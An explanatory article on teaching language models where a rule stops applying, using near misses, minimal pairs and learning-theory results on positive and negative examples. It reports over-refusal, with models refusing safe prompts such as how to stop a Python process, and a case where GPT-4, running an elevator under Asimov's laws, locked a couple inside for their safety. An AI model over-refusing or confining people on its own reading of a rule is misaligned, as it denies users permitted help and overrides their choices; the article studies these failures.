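# Teaching models the boundaries of a rule through generated negative examples

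## Rules, boundaries and three meanings of "negative example"

Developers use generated negative examples to teach a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a text) where a written rule stops applying. They have one model write cases that fall under the rule and similar cases that do not, and then train a model, often a different one, on both. They use this method for classifiers that check conversations against a policy, assistants that must decline some requests and answer others, and assistants whose intended behaviour is set out in a long document of principles.

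*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) released DynaBench, a collection of business rules and chatbot conversations, with each conversation labeled for whether the chatbot broke a rule. One of these rules is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary: "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees." Suppose an appliance repair firm gives this rule to the assistant on its website. Here are four invented things the assistant might tell a customer.

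| What the assistant tells the customer | Standing under the rule |
|---|---|
| The latitude and longitude of a named technician | Clearly forbidden |
| The price of repairing a washing machine | Unrelated to the rule |
| The latitude and longitude of the firm's head office | Allowed, but close to the forbidden case |
| The street on which a named technician is now working | Readers may disagree |

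A rule's scope is the set of cases its writer means it to cover, and its boundary separates those cases from all others. A positive case is inside the scope, and a negative case is outside it. The positive cases of a prohibition are the forbidden ones, such as the technician's coordinates, so "positive" does not imply approval.

The repair price is a negative case, but it teaches very little about the boundary because almost any reading of the rule would exclude it. The head office is more useful because it is a near miss, a negative case that differs from a positive case in one respect that matters to the rule, here whose position the coordinates give. A learner who saw only positive cases would have little reason to limit the rule to employees' coordinates rather than apply it to all coordinates. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) traces the term to work by Winston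 in 1970, where a near miss ideally differed from a positive example in only one way, so that the learner had fewer candidates to consider when looking for the conditions required for membership.

A minimal pair consists of a positive case and a near miss made by changing as little of it as possible. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that has models write training data for rules like this one, and it includes something close to a minimal pair. A customer with a noisy washing machine asks for the exact coordinates of the nearest technicians on duty. In one version the agent lists the coordinates of three named technicians, and in the other it declines and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead.

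The two versions differ in the respect that matters, but also in an irrelevant one, since only the permitted version contains a sentence of refusal. A classifier trained on many such pairs could get the labels right by detecting the phrase "I'm not able to share". That phrase would then be a surface cue, a feature that goes with the label in the data but does not decide whether the rule applies. DynaBench includes a conversation where the obvious cue suggests the wrong label. The rule forbids bringing up tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the agent recommends a business called "Cayman Shells Ltd." The correct label is a pass because the business sells seashells.

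### How a rule reaches a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The form of these examples depends on the system. A guard model is a separate classifier that judges whether a request or response breaks a policy, so each of its examples consists of a rule, a conversation and a label. An assistant's examples pair requests with answers. The request for a technician's position is paired with a polite refusal, and the request for the head office's position is paired with the coordinates.

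A conversation can pass the guard model because the rule never applied, or because it applied and the agent obeyed it. Only the first kind is a negative case in the sense used here.

Many guard models come with a fixed list of harms, such as violence or hate speech, that doesn't cover a rule about staff locations. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. On their test conversations, Meta's guard model LlamaGuard3 reached an F1 score of only 13.1 out of 100. F1 falls both when a classifier misses violations and when it raises false alarms. Fine-tuning a small general model, Qwen3-4B, on 40,000 examples from the DynaBench training set raised its score from 26.7 to 75.9. No individual rule appears in both the training and the test policies, so the model was not simply recalling rules it had seen.

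A constitution, or model spec, is a document stating how a model should behave, and developers can generate training data from it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the version that the AI company Anthropic proposed:

1. A model answers potentially harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of a principle picked at random from the constitution.
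3. The original model revises the answer, and after several such rounds developers fine-tune a new model on the revisions.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly picked principle. Those choices guide further training by reward.

He and colleagues point out that this procedure has no explicit check for whether a principle applies to the situation. The model that writes the criticism has to infer the principle's scope.

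Developers use models to generate the data mainly because human-made data is expensive. A classifier for one firm's rule needs many labelled conversations, and a firm that adopts the rule today has no archive of leaks and near-leaks. Even DynaBench had only 22 test conversations for the employee-location rule. Mazza and Levi added human-annotated conversations to bring the test set to 112. Their generator, the model that writes the training cases, produced 1,000 training conversations from the rule and ten sample transcripts on arbitrary customer-service topics.

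The drawback of this saving is that the generator can mislabel an example, as it did in the washing-machine conversation. It was instructed to write a *permitted* conversation, with coordinates that had no link to staff, but it wrote the version with three named technicians. That was a positive case with a negative label. Two judge models rejected the label, and the generator then rewrote the conversation with service centres. A model, panel or person that does this checking is called a verifier. Without one, the mistaken case would have gone into the training set as a lesson that disclosing technicians' coordinates is fine.

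### Too wide and too narrow

A model can apply the rule too widely and withhold the head office's coordinates. It can also apply the rule too narrowly and give out a technician's coordinates because the customer wrote "my repairman" instead of "your employee".

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) put this in notation. Let Ω be all the requests on some topic and H the part of Ω that the model should refuse. The ideal behaviour is a function T(x) that equals 1 when the request x is in H and 0 otherwise. A trained model instead refuses x with probability B(x). The model applies the rule too broadly where B(x) is high outside H, and too narrowly where B(x) is low inside H. To study the boundary, they use pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in the intent behind the request.

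An assistant that applies a rule too widely usually over-refuses, meaning that it refuses requests the rule permits. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains a violent verb and the name of an animal but only asks how to stop a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such refusals partly to harmless wording, such as "Can you help me", in the harmful requests used for training.

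Measuring only one of the two errors can make a bad model look good. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer factual questions about politics. Training it on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the target requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but also raised its refusal rate on XSTest, a test containing 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, from 2% to 74%. Most of the apparent progress could have come from the model becoming more likely to refuse in general. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses over-refusal and harmful compliance jointly across several families of benchmarks, which seems the minimum for any claim about a boundary.

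### Three things called negative examples

Researchers use "negative example" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The main subject here is the negative case with its correct label or answer. The head-office conversation goes into the training set labeled "no violation", or the head-office request goes in with the coordinates as the answer. Such an example is negative only because it falls outside the rule, not because anything in it is bad.

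A rejected answer is a response that training marks as worse than another response to the same request. The judge model in the constitutional method produces one each time it picks the better of two answers. Rejected answers can occur on either side of the boundary. The rejected answer gives the coordinates when the customer asks where a technician is, and refuses when the customer asks where the head office is. A dataset can therefore hold thousands of rejected answers but no negative cases, if every request in it falls under the rule. Such a dataset may teach a model how to decline well, but it contains no examples of requests the model should not decline.

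Warned-against content is bad content shown in training text together with a statement that it is bad. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure code. One set of training texts presented the code as correct, and another wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its outputs before this training, 83.3% after training on the code without warnings, and 76.7% after training on the code with warnings. Every output of the model trained with warnings also reproduced the warning format.

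The experiment used a single model of 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The three rates are all multiples of one thirtieth after rounding, which suggests a small sample. These results are too limited to show that warnings make no difference at all, but the jump from 16.7% is large enough to take seriously. A plausible explanation is that the training rewarded the model for predicting the next word, and the next words were insecure code.

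That result doesn't apply to negative examples in general. It gives no reason to expect head-office cases to teach an assistant to leak technicians' positions, because the model learns to produce the right label or answer for a negative case, and neither needs to contain forbidden content. Likewise, if training on rejected answers makes an assistant better at protecting technicians, that is no evidence that it has learned not to apply the rule to the head office. Enkhbayar also distinguishes the warning experiment from training on preferred and rejected answers, since the experiment involved no reward signal.

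### Vague rules and badly learned rules

Careful readers could disagree about whether the rule allows the street in the last row of the table, and training alone cannot solve that problem. A street name is not a GPS coordinate, so someone who reads the rule literally would allow it. Someone who considers the rule's purpose, presumably to keep strangers from tracking down staff, would not.

He and colleagues call this interpretive ambiguity. In their example, GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had reported a deadly outbreak and a strict lockdown, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock the couple in the elevator for their own safety. Most people would object, but it is hard to call this disobedience, because the word "harm" is broad enough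 to support the decision.

A rule is vague where careful readers who know the facts still disagree about its scope. If those readers agree but the model still gets the case wrong, the rule is clear but badly learned. For example, nobody thinks that a safety policy covers stopping a Python program, so a model that refuses to explain how to stop one has learned a clear rule badly. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct labels may still reject harmless queries, and that existing methods give little understanding of why.

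The remedies also differ. Better near misses may correct a badly learned rule. If the rule is vague, whoever labels the street case is deciding what it means, and the model learns that decision as if the rule's author had made it. Someone has to clarify the rule first or knowingly accept the vagueness. As He and colleagues observe, lawmakers sometimes choose broad wording to leave room for situations they cannot foresee, but they have courts and agencies to limit misreadings.

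When Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench, they removed ambiguous rules by hand and had the labelling model score how ambiguous each remaining judgement was, with 10 for a pure guess. In one worked example from the model's instructions, a rule requires food-safety guidance in any discussion of "processing of fish", and a customer asks how to keep farmed fish healthy in a hot climate. The sample answer is that the rule does not apply, because processing starts after the harvest, and the ambiguity score is 5.

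Another example scores a full 10 for a different reason. The rule concerns enterprise customers and is worded clearly enough, but nothing in the conversation indicates what kind of customer is speaking. The instructions require a "not violated" label for every completely ambiguous conversation. That convention is defensible, but it puts all such cases on the same side of the boundary, and a model trained on the labels will learn to do the same.

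Human annotators later agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a deliberately difficult sample of 743 training conversations. The other 7.4% presumably includes both labelling mistakes and cases where it is unclear what the rule covers, but the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them.

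## What labelled examples can settle about a rule

Even when a rule is clear and every label is correct, the examples may leave much of its boundary undetermined. Suppose a rule applies to every whole number from t up, and the learner knows only that t is a whole number from 0 to 100. There are then 101 candidate rules, and each labelled example eliminates those inconsistent with it.

| Examples so far | Values of t that remain | Number of values |
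|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 101 |
| 60, 70 and 80 are positive | 0 to 60 | 61 |
| 5 is also negative | 6 to 60 | 55 |
| 59 is also negative | 60 | 1 |

Once the learner has seen the positive case at 60, the positive cases at 70 and 80 rule out no more candidates, and neither would a thousand more above 60. The negative case at 5 removes six candidates. The near miss at 59 removes the other 54 wrong ones, and would have removed all 60 without the case at 5.

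A learner with only the positive cases could still guess that t is 60, the narrowest rule that fits. If t is really 50, a positive case such as 55 will eventually show that the guess was too high. But a learner who guesses 20 when t is 60 will never see a positive case that contradicts the guess, because every number that is at least 60 is also at least 20.

### Why positive cases are not enough

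E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about this asymmetry in 1967. In his model, the learner has a list of candidate languages, where a language is any set of strings, such as the set of cases that fall under a rule. An opponent picks a language from the list and presents its members one at a time, in any order, eventually including every member. The learner guesses the language after each one, and has identified it in the limit if the guesses are right from some point on. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) recounts Gold's result that no learner can do this in general, even if the candidates are only the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise.

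Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari give a short version of the argument in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025). The candidate rules are "every whole number" and, for each number n, "every whole number except n". The opponent starts listing the numbers but leaves out 7. Eventually the learner has to guess "every whole number except 7", because that may be the true rule. The opponent then presents 7 and leaves out a number that hasn't come up yet, say 1,000. Eventually the learner has to guess "every whole number except 1,000", and the opponent presents 1,000 and leaves a new gap. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so the true rule is "every whole number", and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

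Labels remove the difficulty. If the opponent must also present the numbers outside the rule and label them negative, the learner can guess "every whole number" until a negative label arrives, then name that number as the exception. Gold proved that labels are enough for any countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner always guesses the earliest candidate that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with the true one about some case, and the label for that case eventually arrives and rules the wrong candidate out.

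A learner can never confirm that its current guess at the rule is correct, because the next case might contradict it. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, calls this one-sided evidence and gives program testing as another example, since tests can show that a program is faulty but not that it is correct.

Positive cases are sometimes enough, and Dana Angluin worked out exactly when in 1980. Each candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own cases that no narrower candidate also contains. "Every whole number" has none, because any finite set of numbers leaves out some n and so also fits "all except n". But every finite list of candidates meets the condition, including the 101 thresholds. For a finite list, the learner can put narrower candidates before wider ones and guess the first that contains every case so far, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion,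 Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes.

That guarantee puts no limit on how many examples the learner needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a case with just two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner that has seen only even-length strings can't rule out either one, however many it has seen. Fine-tuning stops after a fixed number of examples, so it may end before the model settles on the right rule.

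Real training data doesn't come from an opponent, but the lack of negative examples is an obstacle even without one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) replaced the opponent with random draws. According to Charikar and colleagues' summary, the chance of a wrong guess can shrink exponentially with the number of examples where identification in the limit is possible, but where it is impossible, no learner can guarantee that the chance shrinks to zero.

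### Producing valid cases is easier than finding the boundary

A learner can produce new valid cases without knowing the boundary. After the positive cases at 60, 70 and 80, every remaining threshold is 60 or lower, so 81, 82 and 83 fall under the rule whichever threshold is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved more generally that, for every countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm that sees only positive cases can eventually produce only new, valid strings. They call this generation in the limit, and it is possible even for lists where identification is impossible.

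*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the algorithm, which at each step collects candidates that contain all the cases so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before it. It then produces a string from a candidate far along the chain. After enough cases, the true language is permanently in the chain and every later candidate lies inside it, so the strings are valid even though the algorithm never identifies the true language.

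The algorithm may lose coverage, producing strings from smaller and smaller parts of the true language. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could avoid invalid strings and still cover the whole language. They proved that, for most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can do this when trained only on valid strings. It becomes possible for every countable list when the training data also include strings from outside the language.

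The gap persists even when the set of possible languages is finite. Flammarion and colleagues studied languages over a fixed alphabet that a machine with at most s states can recognise. Their algorithm uses memory that grows only polynomially in s, and it converges to a subset of the true language that can omit only strings shorter than 2s − 1. Identifying the language exactly takes exponential memory.

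These results imply a problem with generated training data. A model can keep all its positive cases for a rule valid by writing only cases well inside the rule's scope, like 85 and 95 in the example. Every label will be correct, but a classifier trained on these cases will not learn whether the rule covers 55.

A guard model has to judge cases that someone else chose, so it can't keep to the cases it is sure about. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, analysed a similar task, in which a detector sees correct statements and must decide whether everything a language model produces is correct. They proved that such a detector exists exactly when identification in the limit is possible, so for most lists of candidate sets it doesn't exist. When the detector also sees incorrect statements labelled as incorrect,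 it exists for every countable list. The paper is about factual error, but its proof treats the correct statements only as an unknown set, and the cases that a policy permits are also an unknown set. The result concerns the limit, so a developer can't use it to work out whether 40,000 training conversations are enough.

### How many near misses a good teacher needs

In the number example a teacher who knows that t is 60 needs two examples, a positive case at 60 and a near miss at 59. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, generalised this count. A teaching sequence for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other candidate. The teaching dimension of a list of candidates C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

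TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (min |T| over teaching sequences T for c)

In this setup, the sequence of examples must work for any learner whose guesses fit them. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as using the example 17 to mean "the rule is number 17 on the list".

Most written rules have several conditions. Take a version of the employee-location rule that applies when a message gives exact coordinates, the coordinates are an employee's, and the reader is a customer. Suppose the learner considers these three yes-or-no features and five irrelevant ones, such as whether the message is long or whether it mentions a washing machine. Any subset of the eight could be the rule's conditions, so there are 2⁸ = 256 candidate rules.

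The teacher starts with a positive case that has the three relevant features and none of the others. This eliminates every rule that requires an irrelevant feature and leaves 8. The teacher then changes one relevant feature at a time:

- The customer learns that the technician is an hour away, but gets no coordinates.
- The customer gets the coordinates of the head office.
- The firm's own dispatcher gets the technician's coordinates.

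Each near miss proves that the feature it lacks is a condition of the rule, so the number of candidate rules falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. Goldman and Kearns proved that for k conditions out of n features the teaching dimension is k + 1, or n if every feature is a condition. No shorter sequence works, because each negative case can establish at most one condition.

In the same set-up, a negative case eliminates fewer rules the more conditions it fails. After the positive case, 2ᵏ rules remain. A negative case that fails m of the k conditions eliminates only the rules that contain none of those m, which are 1/2ᵐ of the remaining rules. A near miss fails one condition and eliminates half. Telling a customer the price of a repair fails two and eliminates a quarter. With ten conditions, a negative case that fails all of them eliminates one rule in 1,024, and more cases of the same kind eliminate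 nothing further.

The choice of positive case also matters, because if it had been long and mentioned a washing machine, the learner could not have excluded a rule about long messages or washing machines. Goldman and Kearns show that the teacher needs another positive case, with every irrelevant feature reversed, if the learner doesn't know whether a condition requires a feature to be present or absent.

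Rules of other shapes need different numbers of examples. Teaching a box in d dimensions, such as a permitted range for each of d quantities, takes 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners and one near miss beyond each face. If a rule applies on any of several grounds, the teacher can teach each ground separately, with one positive case per ground and one near miss per condition. But this works only if the learner knows the number of grounds. Otherwise, the examples can't rule out an additional ground that covers cases outside them.

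Teaching a model that a rule has no exceptions can take far more examples than teaching it a particular exception. Suppose a rule covers either every case or every case but one, and there are 1,000 possible exceptions. If the rule has an exception, one negative example is enough to teach it, because that example shows which case is excluded. Teaching the rule with no exceptions takes 1,000 positive examples, because each one rules out only one possible exception. A developer may therefore need many examples to teach a model that a prohibition has no exceptions, unless the model already assumes that exceptions are rare.

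### Learners that use differences and learners that ask

Patrick Winston had built a learner around near misses two decades earlier. The program described in Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* worked on scenes like those that children construct from toy blocks. *A Blocks World Learning Example* sets out its procedure:

1. Start with one known instance and use its description as the definition of the concept.
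2. Generalise the definition to include other instances.
3. Restrict the definition to exclude near misses.

In the best-known example from *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, a program learns the concept of an arch, which is two posts with a block across the top. When the program is given a scene labelled "not an arch" in which the posts touch, it compares the scene with its current definition and adds the requirement that the posts stand apart. The program therefore depends on a teacher who picks the scenes well. Murdock (1997), in a summary of the work, describes the method as presenting "a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples".

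In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) lets the learner ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular case falls under the rule. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is right. If the proposal is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, a case on which the proposed rule and the true rule disagree. With both kinds of query, the learner can find any regular language in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the smallest machine for that language and the length of the counterexamples. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* notes that counterexamples alone are not enough for this.

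In the number example, the positive cases at 60, 70 and 80 leave 61 possible values of t. The learner proposes the middle one, 30. If the true value is 60, the counterexample will be a number from 30 to 59 with a negative label, and any of these leaves at most 30 values. If the learner always proposes the middle value, it needs at most five counterexamples before only one value is left. The teacher doesn't have to find the ideal near miss, because the wrong guess already limits the counterexamples to the disputed region.

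### Pairs without labels

A minimal pair is normally labelled to show which member falls under the rule. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, asked what a learner can do without these labels. Their learner knows that exactly one member of each pair is positive, but not which one. Every positive case must eventually appear in some pair.

In the number example, the unlabelled pair 59 and 60 is as useful as a labelled one, because only t = 60 puts the two numbers on different sides of the rule. This works because every candidate covers the higher numbers. If the list also includes rules of the form "every number below t", the pair fits both "60 and up" and "below 60". No further pair can separate these two rules, because a rule and its opposite disagree about every case and so split exactly the same pairs. Li and colleagues proved that,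 on error-free data, such pairs allow a learner to identify strictly fewer lists of rules than positive cases do.

Errors in the examples can reverse the comparison. Suppose the candidate rules are "every number except s", one for each number s, and "every number" is not a candidate. If one positive example may be wrong, positive examples alone cannot settle which rule is correct. Under any of these rules, the learner could be given a list of all the numbers, with s as the single error.

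When the examples are pairs, every correct pair must contain s, the only negative case. The learner can count how many pairs lack each number and choose the number with the lowest count. In an example from Li and colleagues, s is 3 and the pairs are {3,0}, {3,1}, {0,4}, {3,2}, {3,4} and {3,5}, of which {0,4} is an error. The number 3 is missing from one pair, 0 and 4 are each missing from four, and 1, 2 and 5 are each missing from five. This method succeeds after any finite number of errors, even if the learner doesn't know in advance how many there will be.

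The pairs are robust to errors because each correct pair includes a negative case, and for each of these rules that case is always the same. Other lists tolerate fewer errors. If every case is positive under at least one of two rules, and N cases are positive under both, an opponent can make the rules indistinguishable with N/2 wrong pairs, rounded up.

If the number of errors grows without limit, however slowly, an opponent who chooses where they fall can make any two rules indistinguishable. This includes the common case where a fixed percentage of the data is wrong. An opponent is the worst case, and correct examples would more easily outnumber errors scattered at random. But a generator's errors may well cluster in particular places, which would make the worst case more realistic.

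### What the counts take for granted

The near miss at 59 narrows the candidates to one only because the learner considers just whole-number thresholds. If it also considers rules with a single exception up to 100, such as "from 60 up, except 73", the five examples in the table leave 92 candidates. In 38 of them, the threshold is 60 and the exception is a higher number that isn't among the examples. In another 53, the threshold is between 6 and 58 and the exception is 59 itself, so the near miss doesn't mark the boundary.

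If t can be any fraction, no finite set of examples narrows it to a single value. This problem can arise even when the list of candidate rules is simple. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes that there is an infinite list of rules with VC dimension 1 in which no rule has a finite teaching set. VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way, and a list with a value of 1 is about as simple as an infinite list gets. For fractions the problem is minor, because examples at 59.99 and 60 leave only a small gap, which a developer could accept. Unseen exceptions are a more serious problem because they can lie anywhere.

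Eliminating candidates also assumes that the labels are correct. If someone marks 59 as positive when t is 60, the learner discards the true rule. Together with the negative case at 5, this label leaves 54 candidate values for t, all of them wrong. Such mistakes are likely among near misses, because cases close to the boundary are hard for both people and generators to label.

Finally, the teacher has to know the boundary. Someone who doesn't know that t is 60 has no reason to choose 59. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways to learn a threshold. With n random labelled examples, the error falls roughly as 1/n. When the learner chooses which cases to ask about, it falls as 1/2ⁿ. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples. A generator that has only the text of a rule is often closer to the learner choosing cases than to the informed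 teacher, and it still needs someone to label the cases it chooses.

Choosing examples isn't easy even for a teacher who knows the boundary. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the minimum cover problem, which is to cover a set of objects with as few of the given subsets as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. A simple greedy method, which always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining candidates, comes within a logarithmic factor of the shortest length. Answering equivalence queries is even harder for the teacher. Someone who writes a policy can say whether it covers the head office's coordinates, but can't inspect everything a classifier would do and report where it goes wrong.

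### The objection that examples never fix a rule

Some philosophers would say that the trouble with exceptions extends beyond this example. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil believes he is continuing in the same way, and nothing in the earlier examples contradicts him. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about the rest.

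Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, so adding more examples, even negative ones, doesn't answer this objection. Suppose that every training conversation for the employee-location rule comes from an appliance repair firm. The data then fit both "never disclose the coordinates of employees" and "never disclose the coordinates of employees of repair firms". Near misses from the same firm can't separate the two, however carefully someone writes them. A positive case from a hospital would rule out the second, but "employees of repair firms and hospitals" would still fit.

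The usual reply is that no learner starts out treating every conceivable rule as equally plausible. Heinz (2010) reports a consensus that feasible learning requires "restricted, structured hypothesis spaces". People who hear "add 2" share a strong expectation about how to continue, and with that expectation a few examples are enough. On this view, Wittgenstein and Goodman are partly right, since examples select a rule only in combination with assumptions that the examples don't supply. In the theory of teaching, those assumptions are the list of candidate rules.

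A learner may also prefer some candidate rules to others. Goldman and Kearns discuss Natarajan's measure, in which the learner always picks the most specific rule that fits the examples. A teacher who can count on this needs only the positive case at 60, because the learner will then choose t = 60. The rule with three conditions likewise takes one positive case instead of four examples. Negative cases are therefore necessary only when the learner may generalise too far.

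Cognitive scientists have argued along similar lines about children, who seem to learn grammar with little information about which sentences are wrong. As Johnson (2004) sets out the argument, some other constraint must keep the child from settling on a language that is too permissive, and since that constraint can't come from the missing evidence, it must be innate. Johnson also warns that people disagree about what Gold's theorem shows. The mathematics does not show that the constraint is innate. A language model's constraint comes from pretraining on a vast amount of human text, which gives some reason to expect that it will favour "employees" over "employees of repair firms".

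Experiments are needed to show how far that expectation holds. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on refusals of political manipulation, it also began refusing harmless requests on other subjects. This suggests at least that a model doesn't reliably learn the narrowest rule that fits its examples.

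## Minimal pairs as training data

Because a model may not settle on the right rule by itself, developers try to choose training data that make the wrong rules fail. Minimal pairs are the most direct way to do this. The argument for them has four steps:

1. A classifier in training picks up any feature that helps it predict the label, whether or not the rule mentions that feature.
2. The two members of a minimal pair have opposite labels and share everything except the edit.
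3. In data made of such pairs, every feature that the edits leave alone therefore occurs equally often with both labels. On its own, it predicts the label no better than a coin toss.
4. Only the edited feature still predicts the label, so the classifier has to learn that one.

If the labels are correct, the first three steps are hard to fault. Most problems arise in the fourth, because the edited feature may be only one part of the rule, or the edit may add a new surface cue.

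### One keyword in the employee-location rule

Suppose a developer collects 50 requests for technicians' locations, which the assistant should refuse, and 50 permitted requests about prices and opening hours. The word "coordinates" appears in every request in the first group and none in the second, so a classifier that only looks for that word scores 100%.

The developer then adds 50 permitted requests for the coordinates of the head office or a service centre. Half of the requests that contain the word are now permitted, so looking for the word gives the right answer on 100 of the 150 examples (67%), the same score as permitting everything.

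A slightly more complicated test still fits all the data, because every forbidden request in the data contains the word "coordinates": refuse if the request contains that word and asks about an employee. A classifier that learned this test would give out a technician's position to any customer who asked for the "latitude and longitude" instead. To rule out this test, the developer needs forbidden requests that don't contain the word.

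| Training data | Keyword alone | Keyword and employee | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 forbidden with the word, 50 permitted without it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus 50 permitted with the word | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus 50 forbidden without the word | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The near misses show that the word isn't enough to make a request forbidden. Only the extra positive cases show that it isn't necessary.

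Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't have helped. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) consider a word that appears equally often with two labels, and a writer who discards a fraction r of the cases where it appears with one of them. The other label then accompanies the word in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases. If the writer discards half of the permitted requests containing "coordinates", two thirds of the remaining requests containing it are forbidden, whether the dataset has a hundred examples or a million.

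Gardner and colleagues also worked out when edits remove such a cue from the edited texts. In practice, under strong independence assumptions, edits should change the label about half the time for each feature they touch. If every edit changes the label, the inserted words always appear with the new label. A developer who always changes "technician" to "head office" makes "head office" a cue for permission. Some edits should therefore change the wording but keep the label, for example by changing "technician" to "repairman".

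### People revising reviews

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The workers took about five minutes per review. One turned a "thoroughly captivating" film into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one, and others changed the star rating or added a sarcastic aside.

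The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine that uses only word frequencies and of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Word frequencies: original test | Word frequencies: revised test | BERT: original test | BERT: revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
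| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-frequency classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones because it had learned to count "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Editors left these words alone because they describe a genre, so in the combined data each appears with both labels and loses its influence. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two points compared with training on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained less because it relied less on these cues.

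The benefit also carried over to other kinds of text. BERT trained on 3,400 reviews from the mixture was 85.1% accurate on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on 3,400 originals. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 89.4% and 85.3%.

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote contradictions often used words such as "nobody". A classifier that saw only hypotheses got 60.2% of the original items right after training on 8,300 ordinary items, but 44.0% after training on a mixture of the same size that included revised items. Always choosing the most common answer gives 34.7%. For BERT, which saw both sentences, training on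 the mixture raised accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on items with a revised premise and lowered it from 77.8% to 73.5% on the original items.

### A linear model of the benefit

It isn't obvious why a classifier would use a surface cue at all when the feature that decides the label is also in the text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a small linear model. Let x₁ be the deciding feature, x₂ the surface cue and y the label, here treated as a number. A background factor z influences both features:

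x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent, normally distributed noise. With enough data, linear regression puts weight a on x₁ and no weight on x₂, so the cue does no harm. This changes if the learner can observe x₁ only imperfectly, as x₁ plus an error with variance s. Setting a, b, c and the other variances to 1 gives these weights:

weight on x₁ = 3/(3 + 2s), weight on x₂ = s/(3 + 2s)

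With no error, the weights are 1 and 0. With s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The cue gains weight because it carries some information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the error obscures. Similarly, a classifier that can't reliably tell who counts as an employee can improve its guesses by checking for the word "coordinates".

When an editor changes x₁ directly, x₁ is no longer connected to z. The cue is then unrelated to the label, so its weight is zero no matter how poorly the learner observes x₁. Kaushik and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a second model, where the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words of the review.

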